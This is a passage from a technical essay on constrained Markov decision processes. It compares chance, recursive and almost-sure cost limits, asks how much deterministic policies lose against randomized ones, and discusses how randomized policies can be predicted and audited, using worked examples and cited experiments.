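Engineers often compromise with a chance constraint, which might let 1% of episodes break the limit. But this makes randomization useful again. If 1% of trips may break a limit in the three-speed problem, the best policy is to go at medium speed with probability 0.99 and slow with probability 0.01. The average cost falls from 7 to

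$$0.99\times7+0.01\times1=6.94.$$

The 1% allowance for late trips was presumably meant for bad luck, but this trip involves none, so the traveller uses the allowance to be late on purpose. A deterministic traveller can't do this, because going slow would make every trip late.

We can turn a chance constraint into an expectation constraint by adding the running total of the cost to the state and charging a new cost of 1 when an episode breaks the limit. The expected value of this new cost is the probability of a violation, so a 1% limit on that probability becomes an average budget of 0.01. By the theorem on extra actions, some optimal policy then needs at most one extra action if episodes have a fixed length and only finitely many running totals can occur.

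A chance constraint also ignores the size of a violation. Suppose the repair bill is 1,000 dollars with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, and at most 1% of episodes may cost more than 10 dollars. The decision-maker can take the 10-dollar job every time. After a 1,000-dollar bill, the episode has already broken the limit, so the constraint no longer restricts spending in that episode and would allow a hundred more such jobs if they were available.

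Some methods replace the chance constraint with a stricter constraint on an average. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers episodes with $T+1$ steps and a permitted violation probability $\delta$. Each step in an unsafe state has a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$, and each step in a safe state has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$. Without discounting, the total is the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. If this total is at most 0 on average, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, so the probability that an episode contains an unsafe step is also at most $\delta$. However, a policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still violate the average one. If 1% of episodes contain five unsafe steps each and the rest contain none, the chance constraint holds for $\delta=0.01$, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, which exceeds $\delta$.

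A guarantee of safety "with high probability" may refer to the learning process rather than to individual episodes. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, it means that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses has an expected cost within the budget. Single episodes under those policies can still exceed the budget.

### Renewing the constraint after every step

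Strict limits also have an advantage when the decision-maker might want to revise a plan. In an MDP without constraints, an optimal policy satisfies Bellman's principle of optimality, which means that the rest of the policy is still optimal from every state it reaches. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that with constraints on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy can violate this principle.

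Suppose that a worker is permanently assigned to one of two factories at random, with equal probability. Running the machine earns 2 a day in the first factory and 1 a day in the second, and the machine may run on at most half of all days on average. The best policy is to run it every day in the first factory and never in the second, which earns 1 a day on average. But a worker who reapplied the limit on arrival would run the machine on half the days in either factory, because running it every day in the first breaks the limit and never running it in the second leaves the whole allowance unused.

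Haviv found that constraints on each run (sample-path constraints) avoid this problem. Under such a constraint, the worker runs the machine every other day in either factory and has no reason to change plans on arrival. The average falls to 0.75 a day.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem for a decision-maker who can't see the true state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the decision-maker gets only noisy observations and uses them to update a probability for each possible state. In the paper's example, a rover has to drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A earns more, but it is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks costs 10 in wheel damage. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. The expected cost may be at most 5.

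If the sensor reports rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8. The optimal policy still takes tunnel A, because the sensor is equally likely to report no rocks, which lowers the expected cost to 2, and the average of 8 and 2 is exactly 5. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". Banning randomization wouldn't prevent it, because the policy that always takes tunnel A is deterministic.

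They propose imposing the budget again at every history. At each point, the expected cost so far, given the observations, plus the expected future cost must be within the original budget. A rover that has just received a report of rocks can no longer rely on lower costs in luckier runs to offset its own, so it must avoid tunnel A.

If every episode must stay within the cost limit, some deterministic policy that depends on the history is optimal, provided at least one policy meets the limit. If a policy randomizes between two actions, the limit must hold in every history that can follow either one. Each action is therefore acceptable by itself, and the decision-maker can take the better one. Bellman's principle also holds again once the state includes the remaining allowance.

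Ho and colleagues compared their recursive algorithm with CGCP, an earlier method that limits only the average cost from the start. The table shows the average reward of both methods and how often the expected cost so far exceeded the budget under CGCP. The expected cost so far never exceeded the budget under the recursive algorithm.

| Problem | Runs over budget with CGCP | Reward with CGCP | Reward with recursive limits |
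| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified cave | 51% | 12.00 | 10.00 |
| Larger cave with tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 1.03 |
| Rock sampling, small | 51% | 10.43 | 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, medium | 41% | 11.98 | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, large | 36% | 10.78 | 6.61 |

In the simplified cave, replanning with CGCP after every observation kept the rover within the budget but earned only 6.12, because the rover still took its first step under a plan that it later abandoned.

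Recursive limits are weaker than almost-sure ones when the state is hidden, since a rover can still hit rocks that it had good reason to think were absent. The two are equivalent when the decision-maker can see the state and the costs. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) prove this in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* for problems where an adversary chooses the transition probabilities. After the last step there is nothing left to average over, so a constraint that holds at every decision point holds for every possible episode. Conversely, if every possible episode meets the constraint, so does every average of them. Mixing a safe action with an unsafe one therefore gains nothing under their per-step constraint.

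### The price of a strict limit

Applying a requirement to every episode instead of to the average can greatly reduce the reward. In an example by Ganguly and Ghosh, the decision-maker has to collect at least half a unit of something. The first option has a 50% chance of providing one unit and a reward of 1, and otherwise provides nothing. The second option always provides one unit but no reward. If the requirement applies to the average, the decision-maker can always take the first option, which provides half a unit and a reward of 0.5 on average. If it applies to every episode, the decision-maker has to take the second option and earns no reward.

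The better policy in this example is deterministic, so the whole loss comes from the strict limit and none of it from giving up randomization. But in the example with ten steps of work or rest, the strict limit causes no loss, because the decision-maker controls every cost and can stop after two steps of work.

Sometimes no policy satisfies a strict limit. If every route to the airport has even a tiny chance of a long traffic jam, nobody can promise to arrive on time on every trip. An average or chance constraint can allow for a jam that is unlikely enough, but an almost-sure constraint is violated if the jam has any chance of happening. Ganguly and Ghosh encounter this problem when the adversary can move the process to any state. The policy must then meet the requirement even after the worst move, and one sufficiently bad state can make this impossible.

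Noisy observations make strict limits even more restrictive. The rover's sensor is wrong 20% of the time, so no finite number of readings showing no rocks can reduce the probability of rocks in tunnel A to zero. A strict limit of 5 would therefore keep the rover out of the tunnel forever. Ho and colleagues consider worst-case limits "overly conservative" for such problems and propose recursive limits as a compromise.

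### Violation rates in experiments

Researchers who train agents under constraints usually report the average cost per episode. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) also reports how often episodes exceed the budget and by how much. The paper's agents have to adapt to new tasks from experience, without further training. In two of the tasks, a simulated robot, HalfCheetah or Ant, incurs costs when it runs faster than a speed limit it can't observe.

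The table compares three methods. Safe AD imitates a teacher that was learning similar tasks. A-Lag adds to Safe AD a Lagrange multiplier that makes costly actions less likely after an episode that went over budget. CDT, an earlier method, chooses actions based on a target reward and the remaining budget. The last column averages the excess over all episodes, counting those within budget as zero, so it equals the violation rate times the average overrun among episodes that went over budget.

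| Task | Method | Episodes over budget | Average overrun in those episodes | Average excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 12.3% | 20 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 15.8% | 13 | 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah | CDT | 23.9% | 85 | 20.2 |
| Ant | Safe AD | 35.6% | 6 | 2.2 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 18.4% | 12 | 2.2 |
| Ant | CDT | 36.4% | 111 | 40.5 |

On HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD but went over budget more often. On Ant, A-Lag went over budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by twice as much each time. CDT and Safe AD had almost the same violation rate on Ant, but CDT's average excess was 18 times as large. Looking only at the average cost or only at the violation rate would have missed some of these differences.

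Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested trained policies on simulated robots with a cost budget of 25 per episode. They ran each policy for 100 episodes and measured the average cost of the costliest 10%. In the navigation tasks, where a robot has to avoid hazards, some policies were within the budget on average but far over it in their worst episodes. On the PointGoal1 task, policies trained with a standard algorithm, CPO, had an average cost of 19, but the costliest tenth of their episodes averaged 139. On PointPush1, the figures for the paper's own method, OQ-SAC, were 20 and 204.

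All these policies were deterministic during the tests, because Tetteh and Fleming switched off the random variation that the agents use in training. The layout of the course still changed from one episode to the next. The costly episodes therefore came from differences between episodes, and a ban on randomized policies would not have prevented them.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the worst episodes within the budget on PointGoal1 by tightening the constraints in four ways. One method added the remaining budget to the state, much as McMahan and Zhu do, and penalized the agent once it had exceeded the budget. None of the methods worked. As the penalties increased, the reward fell towards zero, while the tenth of episodes with the highest costs still had an average cost of more than about 130.

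Simulated running robots did much better. In the tests, OQ-SAC earned a high reward on HalfCheetah without incurring any costs, and 99.5% of its episodes on Walker2d were within the budget. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst episodes are controllable when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On the navigation task PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both. But these results come from trained policies, so they don't show whether a safe policy with a high reward is impossible on the navigation tasks or whether training failed to find one.

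## How much a deterministic policy gives up

In the example with a left and a right state, the loss from requiring a deterministic policy can be almost as large as the gap between the best and the worst policy. The loss cannot exceed that gap in any problem. In many problems it is much smaller, and in some it is zero.

With a single constraint, the loss depends on how much a decision in one state matters. If the optimum is not deterministic, some optimal mixture draws from two deterministic policies that differ in only one state $s$. One of them, $d_1$, costs less than the budget, and the other, $d_2$, costs more. If the mixture follows $d_2$ with probability $w$, then always following $d_1$ loses

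$$w\,\big[J_r(d_2)-J_r(d_1)\big].$$

Since $d_1$ is feasible, the best deterministic policy loses at most this much. The difference in brackets is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ under $d_2$, times the gain from taking $d_2$'s action there once and then following $d_1$. The loss is therefore small if the process rarely reaches $s$, or if the two actions are almost equally good.

For the commuter with a budget of 6 dollars, $s$ is home, where every morning starts. Driving takes 20 minutes less than walking and waiting for trains, and the best mixture drives with probability $\tfrac34$, so the loss is $\tfrac34 \times 20 = 15$ minutes. In the clinical trials of Baas and colleagues, the loss is very small because there are so many states that the action in any one of them barely matters.

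The bound doesn't carry over to several constraints, because every policy in the mixture may then be infeasible, as in the three-speed trip.

### Continuous states

The three-speed traveller who chooses a speed based on the temperature matches the 60/40 policy without flipping a coin. The traveller would do just as well by reading a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 from a display and going slow whenever $u$ is below 0.6.

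If the display shows only a few different readings, all equally likely, the traveller may be unable to split them 60/40:

| Number of readings | Lowest average cost of a deterministic policy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 2.60 |
| 7 | 2.71 |
| 101 | 2.62 |

Three readings are worse than two, because no multiple of 1/3 lies between 0.5 and 0.6, so the traveller has to go at medium speed on one of them. With four or more readings, the traveller can go slow on as many as the time budget allows and fast on the rest. With $n$ readings, the objective value of this policy is less than $4/n$ above the optimum of 2.6.

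The loss disappears in the limit of atomless problems, in which no single state has positive probability. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) proves that deterministic policies are enough for discounted problems of this kind with bounded rewards and a fixed start distribution. Feinberg and Piunovskiy had shown earlier that deterministic policies are enough if they can also depend on time. The 2018 result removes the need to depend on time, and its proof is much harder.

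For a single total, the main idea is to switch gradually from one deterministic policy to another, a small group of states at a time. Since no state has positive probability, we can make each change in the expected total as small as we like. The expected total therefore takes every value between those of the two policies.

When a policy must match two totals, switching gradually from one action to another may not match both. Suppose a repair shop receives jobs that take between 0 and 60 minutes, spread evenly, and wants to accept half of the jobs and half of the work. Tossing a coin for each job achieves this, with an average of 15 minutes of accepted work per job offered. If the shop instead accepts all jobs below a cut-off and gradually raises the cut-off, it reaches half of the jobs at 30 minutes, but these are the short jobs and average only 7.5 minutes of work per job offered. The shop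 can meet both targets without a coin by accepting jobs that take between 15 and 45 minutes.

Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees that such a set of jobs exists for any finite number of totals. Dvoretzky and colleagues used it to prove the result for problems with one step. Feinberg and Piunovskiy extend the result to problems with many steps, using a geometric argument that adds one total at a time. They also show that Lyapunov's theorem is a special case of their result for the usual kinds of state space.

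Under the theorem's conditions, a deterministic policy gives up nothing, but its actions can still be unpredictable. In the traveller's rule, $u$ replaces the coin, so only someone who sees $u$ can predict the speed. A fresh $u$ at every step can replace a coin toss at every visit. If the decision-maker sees $u$ only once and remembers it, the problem is no longer atomless, but the decision-maker can still use $u$ to select a deterministic policy for the whole episode, as in a mixture.

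*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) calls the atomless assumption mild because physical systems with continuous states usually have random disturbances. The assumption is reasonable for a robot's position or a fluid's speed, but not for a queue, a clinical trial that counts successes, or a road network that sorts roads into a few condition classes.

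### Taking turns

A decision-maker who faces the same choice repeatedly can alternate between options on a fixed schedule instead of choosing at random. The three-speed traveller, for example, can match the averages of the 60/40 policy by repeating a cycle of three slow trips and two fast ones.

Ross proves in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* that, under the unichain condition, a "round-robin type policy" of this kind is optimal for long-run averages with a single constraint.

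Taking turns also works when there are several states. For example, a courier at the depot chooses between two rounds and must keep average emissions to at most 2 units per hour.

| Round | Hours | Earnings | Emissions | Emissions above 2 per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 2 | 40 | 8 | +4 |
| Country | 6 | 60 | 6 | −6 |

Three city rounds and two country rounds balance exactly, taking 18 hours and earning 240, or about 13.3 per hour. Choosing the city with probability 0.6 at each visit to the depot earns the same rate. Each round starts and ends at the depot, so its average length, earnings and emissions don't depend on how the courier chose it, and only the proportions of city and country rounds matter in the long run. The only feasible deterministic policy is to do country rounds all the time, which earns 10 per hour.

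These are proportions of visits. The proportions of time are different, and the courier spends only a third of the time on city rounds. In *Time-Sharing Policies for Controlled Markov Chains*, Altman and Shwartz (1993) study policies that divide time among several simpler policies. They find that this class contains an optimal policy for long-run averages and that these policies are easy to compute and use.

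A fixed rotation requires knowing the right proportions in advance. Randomizing between two policies presents a similar difficulty. *Implementation Issues for Markov Decision Processes* notes that the right probability solves a "(highly) nonlinear equation", which may not be available.

A steering policy avoids this calculation by choosing each round based on the emissions so far. The courier keeps a running total of the last column in the table and does a country round whenever the total is above zero, and a city round otherwise. Starting from zero, the total goes to 4, −2, 2, −4 and back to 0, which again takes three city rounds and two country rounds. If country rounds turn out to emit 7 units instead of 6, the fixed rotation exceeds the limit, with 38 units in 18 hours. The steering policy adjusts to five city rounds for every four country rounds.

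Ross conjectured that a steering policy is also optimal. It depends on the whole history, but the courier needs to store only one extra number. *Steering policies for controlled Markov chains under a recurrence condition* (Ma and Makowski, 1999) defines steering as adaptively alternating between two policies to bring the observed average cost to a target. It proves that the observed averages converge if a recurrence condition holds, which roughly means that the process keeps returning to the same states. An earlier report on this work, *Steering Policies for Markov Decision Processes Under a Recurrence Condition*, lists among the applications a wide class of finite problems with one constraint, which *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) had studied.

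Even if the courier's emissions vary at random from round to round, the rule keeps pushing the running total back towards zero, so the average excess per round tends to zero. If $p$ is the long-run share of city rounds, then $4p-6(1-p)=0$, so $p=0.6$ and the courier's earnings are optimal. Ross's conjecture therefore holds in cases like this one, where the policy switches only at a state the process keeps returning to. It is less clear that Ma and Makowski's condition covers every problem in Ross's class.

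Alternating between policies works only if the budget applies to the average over many rounds, so it doesn't help a traveller who makes a single trip.

### Timetables for discounted costs

Discounting makes the order of actions matter. In the one-state problem with a discount factor of 0.9, the timetable that takes the risky action whenever its discounted cost fits within the remaining budget meets a budget of 5 exactly. The same method works for every budget between 0 and 10, where 10 is the total discounted cost of always taking the risky action.

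To prove this, let $R_t$ be the budget left before step $t$. The risky action costs $\gamma^t$ at that step, and taking it at every step from $t$ onwards would cost $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. We need to show that $R_t$ never exceeds this amount, so that later steps can always use up what is left. This is true at the start, because the budget is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. At each step there are two cases:

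- If the risky action fits, both $R_t$ and the amount that later steps can use fall by $\gamma^t$, so the inequality still holds.
- If it doesn't fit, then $R_t<\gamma^t$. Later steps can use $\gamma^{t+1}/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least $\gamma^t$ whenever $\gamma\ge\tfrac12$.

The amount of budget that later steps can use shrinks to zero, so the unused budget also shrinks to zero. If the risky action also earns 1 each time, the timetable earns exactly as much as the randomized optimum.

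In practice, the timetable can be short. With a budget of 5, stopping after the twelfth step leaves only 0.0006 unused, a loss of about 0.01%.

When the discount factor is below $\tfrac12$, there are gaps between the costs that timetables can achieve. With $\gamma=0.4$, taking the risky action at the first step costs 1, while taking it at every later step instead costs $0.4/0.6\approx0.67$ in total. No timetable has a cost between these two numbers. With a budget of 0.9, the best timetable therefore earns 0.67 and the randomized optimum earns 0.9, so the loss is 26%. With a discount factor of 0, only the first step counts, so a clock doesn't help, as in the example with a left and a right state.

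Problems with more states can also have a gap between the best deterministic policy and the best randomized one. The policies in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* can depend on the time step, but they may still need to randomize before they become deterministic. This randomization adds up to $K$ extra actions in total, where $K$ is the number of constraints.

### Training directly for a deterministic policy

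Many control problems also have continuous actions, which is another reason for the loss to vanish. Suppose a 12-kilometre trip at speed $v$ takes $12/v$ hours and burns $v^2$ units of fuel. Choosing between speeds 2 and 6 with a fair coin takes 4 hours and burns 20 units on average. Driving at speed 3 also takes 4 hours but burns only 9 units. When costs curve upwards like this, a single intermediate action is better than a mix of extremes. The three-speed trip is different because its medium speed is a poor compromise.

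Rozada and colleagues rely on both properties. They prove that atomless problems have no duality gap even when only deterministic policies are allowed. At the best Lagrange multipliers, the highest combined reward therefore equals the value of the constrained optimum. The multipliers alone may still not identify an optimal policy, so the method adds a small penalty on large actions and another on the multipliers.

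The convergence proof assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint by a margin and that long-run values don't change too abruptly with the action. The most demanding assumption is that an action's value, with the penalty added, is concave in the action, so it has no separate peaks. Linear systems with quadratic costs satisfy this, but many other systems don't.

If the values are concave even without the penalty and are known exactly, the final policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimal reward and of meeting the constraint after a number of updates that grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^6$. A version that learns from simulated runs needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^{18}$ runs, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 262,144.

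Rozada and colleagues tested the learning version on two tasks. In the first, an agent moves towards a target point in the plane with a constraint on its velocity. In the second, a controller slows down a fluid while limiting the total control effort. In both tasks, an earlier method, PGDual, earned about the same average reward as the new method, but its policies kept oscillating and violated the constraint, while the new method settled on a feasible policy. These results show that a deterministic policy can be competitive with an existing method, but Rozada and colleagues did not compare it with a randomized optimum.

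### Switching off the noise

Another approach is to randomize only during training, so that the agent tries different actions. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) studies two versions. One adds noise to every action. The other adds noise to the policy's parameters at the start of each episode and follows the resulting deterministic policy for the whole episode, much like a mixture.

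They prove that removing the noise changes the expected reward and each expected cost by at most

$$L\,\sigma\sqrt d.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, and halving it halves the bound. The number of action dimensions or policy parameters that receive noise is $d$. The constant $L$ measures how strongly a small change in an action or parameter can affect an expected total. For noise in the actions, $L$ also depends on the episode length.

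The bound assumes that small changes in the policy have small effects, and that the noise is centred on a usable deterministic policy. The 60/40 traveller has no such policy between the two speeds. Always choosing the more likely speed means going slow on every trip, which takes too long. The randomness is part of the solution here, so we can't remove it after training as we might remove exploration noise.

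A deterministic final policy also makes training slower in theory. In Montenegro and colleagues' analysis, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ with randomized policies takes a number of samples that grows as $1/\epsilon^4$ to $1/\epsilon^6$, ignoring logarithms. The exponent depends on how reliably the gradient leads to the best policy. The range becomes $1/\epsilon^6$ to $1/\epsilon^8$ if the noise shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$ so that removing it does less damage.

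Even then, the guarantee leaves a constant error. One term in the bound is proportional to $\sigma/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the strength of a penalty on large Lagrange multipliers, so it stays the same if $\sigma$ and $\omega$ shrink together. Making it vanish would require $\sigma$ to shrink like $\epsilon^2$, which by the same formula would raise the exponents to between 8 and 10. The problem may be less serious in practice, because the term is based on the largest multipliers that the method allows. However, Montenegro and colleagues warn that very low noise may make learning impractically slow.

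Their experiments average five training runs per setting and plot the rewards and costs with and without noise:

| Task | Constraint | Effect of switching off the noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-dimensional linear control | Average cost of actions at most 0.9 | Similar reward; with action noise, a clear fall in cost that brought the policy within budget |
| Simulated robot with control of velocity and acceleration | Average cost at most 1,000 | Smaller violations, especially with parameter noise |
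| Swimmer and Hopper robots | Limit on control energy | Larger changes in cost at higher noise levels |
| Grid world with walls | Average cost at most 0.2 | Almost no change in reward or cost |

The lower costs are easy to explain when the cost is the square of the action. If the noise-free action is $a$ and the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected cost is $a^2+\sigma^2$, so the noise uses up $\sigma^2$ of the cost limit. Switching off the noise makes the policy deterministic and lowers its expected cost. For Swimmer and Hopper, an intermediate noise level during training gave the best deterministic policies that stayed within the limit.

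### Measuring the gap in finite problems

The grid world experiment is the most relevant to the original disagreement because its states and actions are finite. Its policies choose moves in each cell with probabilities that depend on 196 trained parameters. The small change after switching off the noise suggests that training had already produced a nearly deterministic policy. But the experiment used a single budget, and it compared a trained policy with and without noise. Both versions may differ from the best policies of their kind.

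Measuring the loss properly requires finding both the best randomized policy and the best deterministic one for the same problem, preferably at many budgets. Such comparisons are scarce, but the commuter's problem is small enough to solve by hand. The table shows the average journey time in minutes. A clock rule here may count the trains the commuter has waited for, but it uses no randomness.

| Budget in dollars | Best deterministic policy | Best clock rule | Randomized optimum |
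| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50 | 47 | 45 |
| 4 | 50 | 44 | 40 |
| 6 | 50 | 38 | 35 |
| 7 | 50 | 38 | 32.5 |
| 8 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| 12 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

If every budget between 0 and 12 dollars is equally likely, the journey takes 43.3 minutes on average with the best deterministic policy, 39.3 with the best clock rule and 36 with the randomized optimum. The average loss is 7.3 minutes without a clock and 3.3 with one. The loss is largest for budgets just below 8 dollars, at almost 20 minutes without a clock and almost 8 with one.

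## Whether a randomized policy can be predicted and audited

A deterministic policy adds minutes to the commute, but this may be worthwhile if other people have to predict or check what the commuter does. How much it helps them depends on whether they want to predict the next action, confirm that a past action followed the policy, or find out whether average costs are within the budget.

### Predicting the next action

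McMahan calls deterministic policies "inherently predictable". An observer who knows the policy and sees the current state can name the next action. With a sparse randomized optimum, the observer can still do this in all but at most $K$ states, and knows the action probabilities in the rest. The operator can publish a table of fixed actions, with a short list of action probabilities for the exceptions.

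How often an observer guesses wrong depends on how often the process reaches states where the policy randomizes and how close to even the probabilities are there. The commuter's best policy randomizes only at home, where every morning starts. With a budget of $b$ dollars, up to 8, the commuter drives with probability $b/8$ and otherwise walks and waits for trains. At a budget of 7.99 dollars, an observer who always predicts driving is wrong on one morning in 800. At 4 dollars, the observer is wrong on half of all mornings, whatever the prediction.

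A mixture is fully predictable once the observer knows the draw. Even if the operator keeps the draw secret, the first few actions can reveal it. In one of the mixtures for the van with two villages, the van takes both main streets on 30% of trips, only the first on 20% and neither on 50%. After seeing the van take the first main street, an observer knows it will take the second with probability $0.3/0.5=0.6$. After seeing it take the first bypass, the observer knows it will take the second bypass too. If the driver draws separately in each village, the first choice doesn't help predict the second.

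A deterministic policy can still be unpredictable to outsiders. A customer who doesn't know the courier's running total of emissions can't tell whether the next round will be in the city or the country.

Sometimes the operator wants to prevent prediction. If a tax office published a deterministic rule for choosing whom to audit, evaders would learn how to avoid an audit. Similarly, if a checkpoint searched every tenth bag, smugglers would soon work out the pattern. The public may still want to confirm afterwards that officers chose people at random and did not single anyone out. That requires a way to reproduce the choices later without letting outsiders predict them beforehand.

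### Reproducing a past action

Suppose the three-speed traveller's log records a fast trip on a day when the traveller was in a hurry. The 60/40 policy allows fast trips, so the traveller may have followed the die or ignored it. Even if the policy called for fast trips only 1% of the time, one fast trip would not prove which had happened.

According to a post on an LSE blog, a computerised lottery may take its randomness from the time of day, network usage or mouse movements. Nobody can recreate these later, so even someone with the full code can't confirm that the right person won.

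The usual remedy is to compute pseudorandom numbers from a short starting value called a seed. For trip number $t$, the program computes a number $u_t$ between 0 and 1 from the seed and $t$, and the traveller goes slow if $u_t<0.6$. The numbers look random to anyone without the seed, but an auditor who has it can recompute them all. The auditor also needs a record of the state at each step, as with a deterministic policy. Logging the seed also lets developers repeat the same draws, which largely answers Delgrange and colleagues' complaint that randomization makes debugging harder.

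It doesn't prove the draw was honest, though. A traveller who wants to go fast on five particular trips can try seeds until all five come out fast. Each seed works with probability $0.4^5\approx0.01$, so this takes about 98 attempts on average, which a computer can make in a fraction of a second. In a real case of tampering with a draw, an employee of the association behind Hot Lotto, an American lottery, installed software on the computer that drew the numbers and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets.

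To rule out a later change of seed, the operator can commit to one in advance:

1. The operator picks a seed, adds some random padding and computes a short digital fingerprint of the two together.
2. The operator publishes the fingerprint before the first decision. Nobody can feasibly work out the seed from it or find another seed with the same fingerprint.
3. After the last decision, the operator reveals the seed and the padding. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint, and then the draws.

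Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes how the computer scientist Ed Felten would use this idea in airport security. Before the checkpoint opens each morning, the Transportation Security Administration would pick a random value and commit to it. At the end of the day, the public could see the value and verify that the officers hadn't just picked people whose looks they disliked.

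Even with a commitment, an operator who knows in advance which cases will come up can try many seeds and publish the fingerprint of the one they prefer. A public random number prevents this. After the operator commits to a value $R$ between 0 and 1, someone rolls dice in public to produce another value $Q$, and the seed is the fractional part of $R+Q$. If $Q$ is uniformly distributed, so is the seed, whatever the operator chose for $R$. Because $R$ stays secret until the end of the day, knowing $Q$ doesn't help a smuggler predict the draws. The operator must also fix in advance which draw belongs to which case, or they could put the cases in an order that suits them after seeing the draws.

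If the operator refuses to reveal $R$, the public knows that something is wrong but not what it is. Zero-knowledge proofs, a more complex cryptographic technique, avoid this by letting the operator attach to each decision a proof that the decision follows from the committed policy and seed, without disclosing either.

Fixing the random seed turns a state-wise randomized policy into a deterministic rule that depends on both the state and the time. Anyone who knows the policy and the seed can predict the action in any state at any time, while everyone else still faces the same action probabilities. The operator can therefore decide who can predict the policy's actions, and when.

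Being able to repeat a random draw does not justify its result. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári accepts that carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers could make reproducibility less of a problem, but he considers accountability and explainability unsolved. One of his examples is a website where the roll of a die determines what each customer sees.

In the three-speed trip, if a client asks why trip 17 was fast, the traveller can show that $u_{17}$ was 0.83. This proves that the draw was not rigged, but it is not a reason to go fast. The traveller can also explain why 40% of trips are fast, since slow and fast are equally good at the right price for time and a 60/40 split uses up the time budget exactly. That still doesn't explain why trip 17 was one of them. A deterministic traveller can give a reason specific to trip 17, namely that slow would have broken the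 time limit and fast the fuel limit. Logging cannot provide a reason of this kind for a randomized policy.

Accountability seems easier to restore. Whoever chose the probabilities can answer for them, and committing to a random seed in advance prevents that person from blaming chance for their own choice.

### Checking the budget

An auditor who has the model can compute a policy's expected cost without watching any episodes. In the one-state problem with a risky and a safe action and a discount factor of 0.9, choosing between the actions with a fair coin gives an expected cost of 5, which equals the budget. In larger problems, the auditor finds the expected cost by solving a system of linear equations, whether or not the policy randomizes.

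The model may be wrong, however, so auditors also want evidence from logs, and logs give only an estimate. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the cost of one episode. The average over $n$ independent episodes then has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$ and is approximately normal when $n$ is large. With 95% confidence, the true mean is below the observed average plus $1.645\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. To make this margin at most 0.5, the auditor needs

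$$n\ge\Big(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{0.5}\Big)^2.$$

Tossing a coin at every step gives a variance of about 1.32, so $n$ must be at least 14.2, which means 15 episodes. Tossing it once per episode gives a variance of 25, so $n$ must be at least 270.6, which means 271 episodes. The two policies have the same expected cost, but the second takes about 19 times as much data to audit.

Even these samples show only that the mean is probably below about 5.5. They can't show that it is at most 5. A policy that uses up its budget exactly will have an observed average above 5 about half the time, however long the auditor watches. To pass such a test reliably, the policy needs some slack. Suppose the decision-maker lowers the probability of the risky action to 0.45, so that the expected cost is 4.5. The last row of the table shows how many episodes give the auditor a 95% chance of being able to conclude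 that the mean is below 5:

| | Coin at every step | One draw per episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation at a mean cost of 5 | 1.15 | 5 |
| Episodes for a margin of 0.5 | 15 | 271 |
| Episodes to show that a mean of 4.5 is below 5 | 57 | 1,072 |

If each risky action also earns 1, this slack reduces the reward by a tenth. An operator who must prove compliance from logs therefore can't use the whole budget, and how much slack they need depends on whether the policy randomizes once or at every step.

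A single episode can't show whether a policy complies with the constraint. With one draw per episode, the feasible policy costs 10 in half of all episodes, so a cost of 10 doesn't show that the decision-maker always takes the risky action. Nor does a cost of 0 show that the policy is feasible, because a policy that takes the risky action for the whole episode with probability 0.9 has an expected cost of 9 but still costs 0 in one episode in ten.

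One episode over the limit proves that a policy violates an almost-sure constraint, but an auditor can't prove compliance by sampling episodes. After 300 episodes without a violation, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that at most 1% of episodes break the limit.

People who review decisions one at a time can miss the same kind of problem. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that rated the risk of incidents in drug factories. Each rating looked reasonable, and a quality team approved it. The reviewers didn't notice that one site never received a high rating until they compared several months of ratings. The tool was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, and the tool rated incidents low when it found no familiar words.

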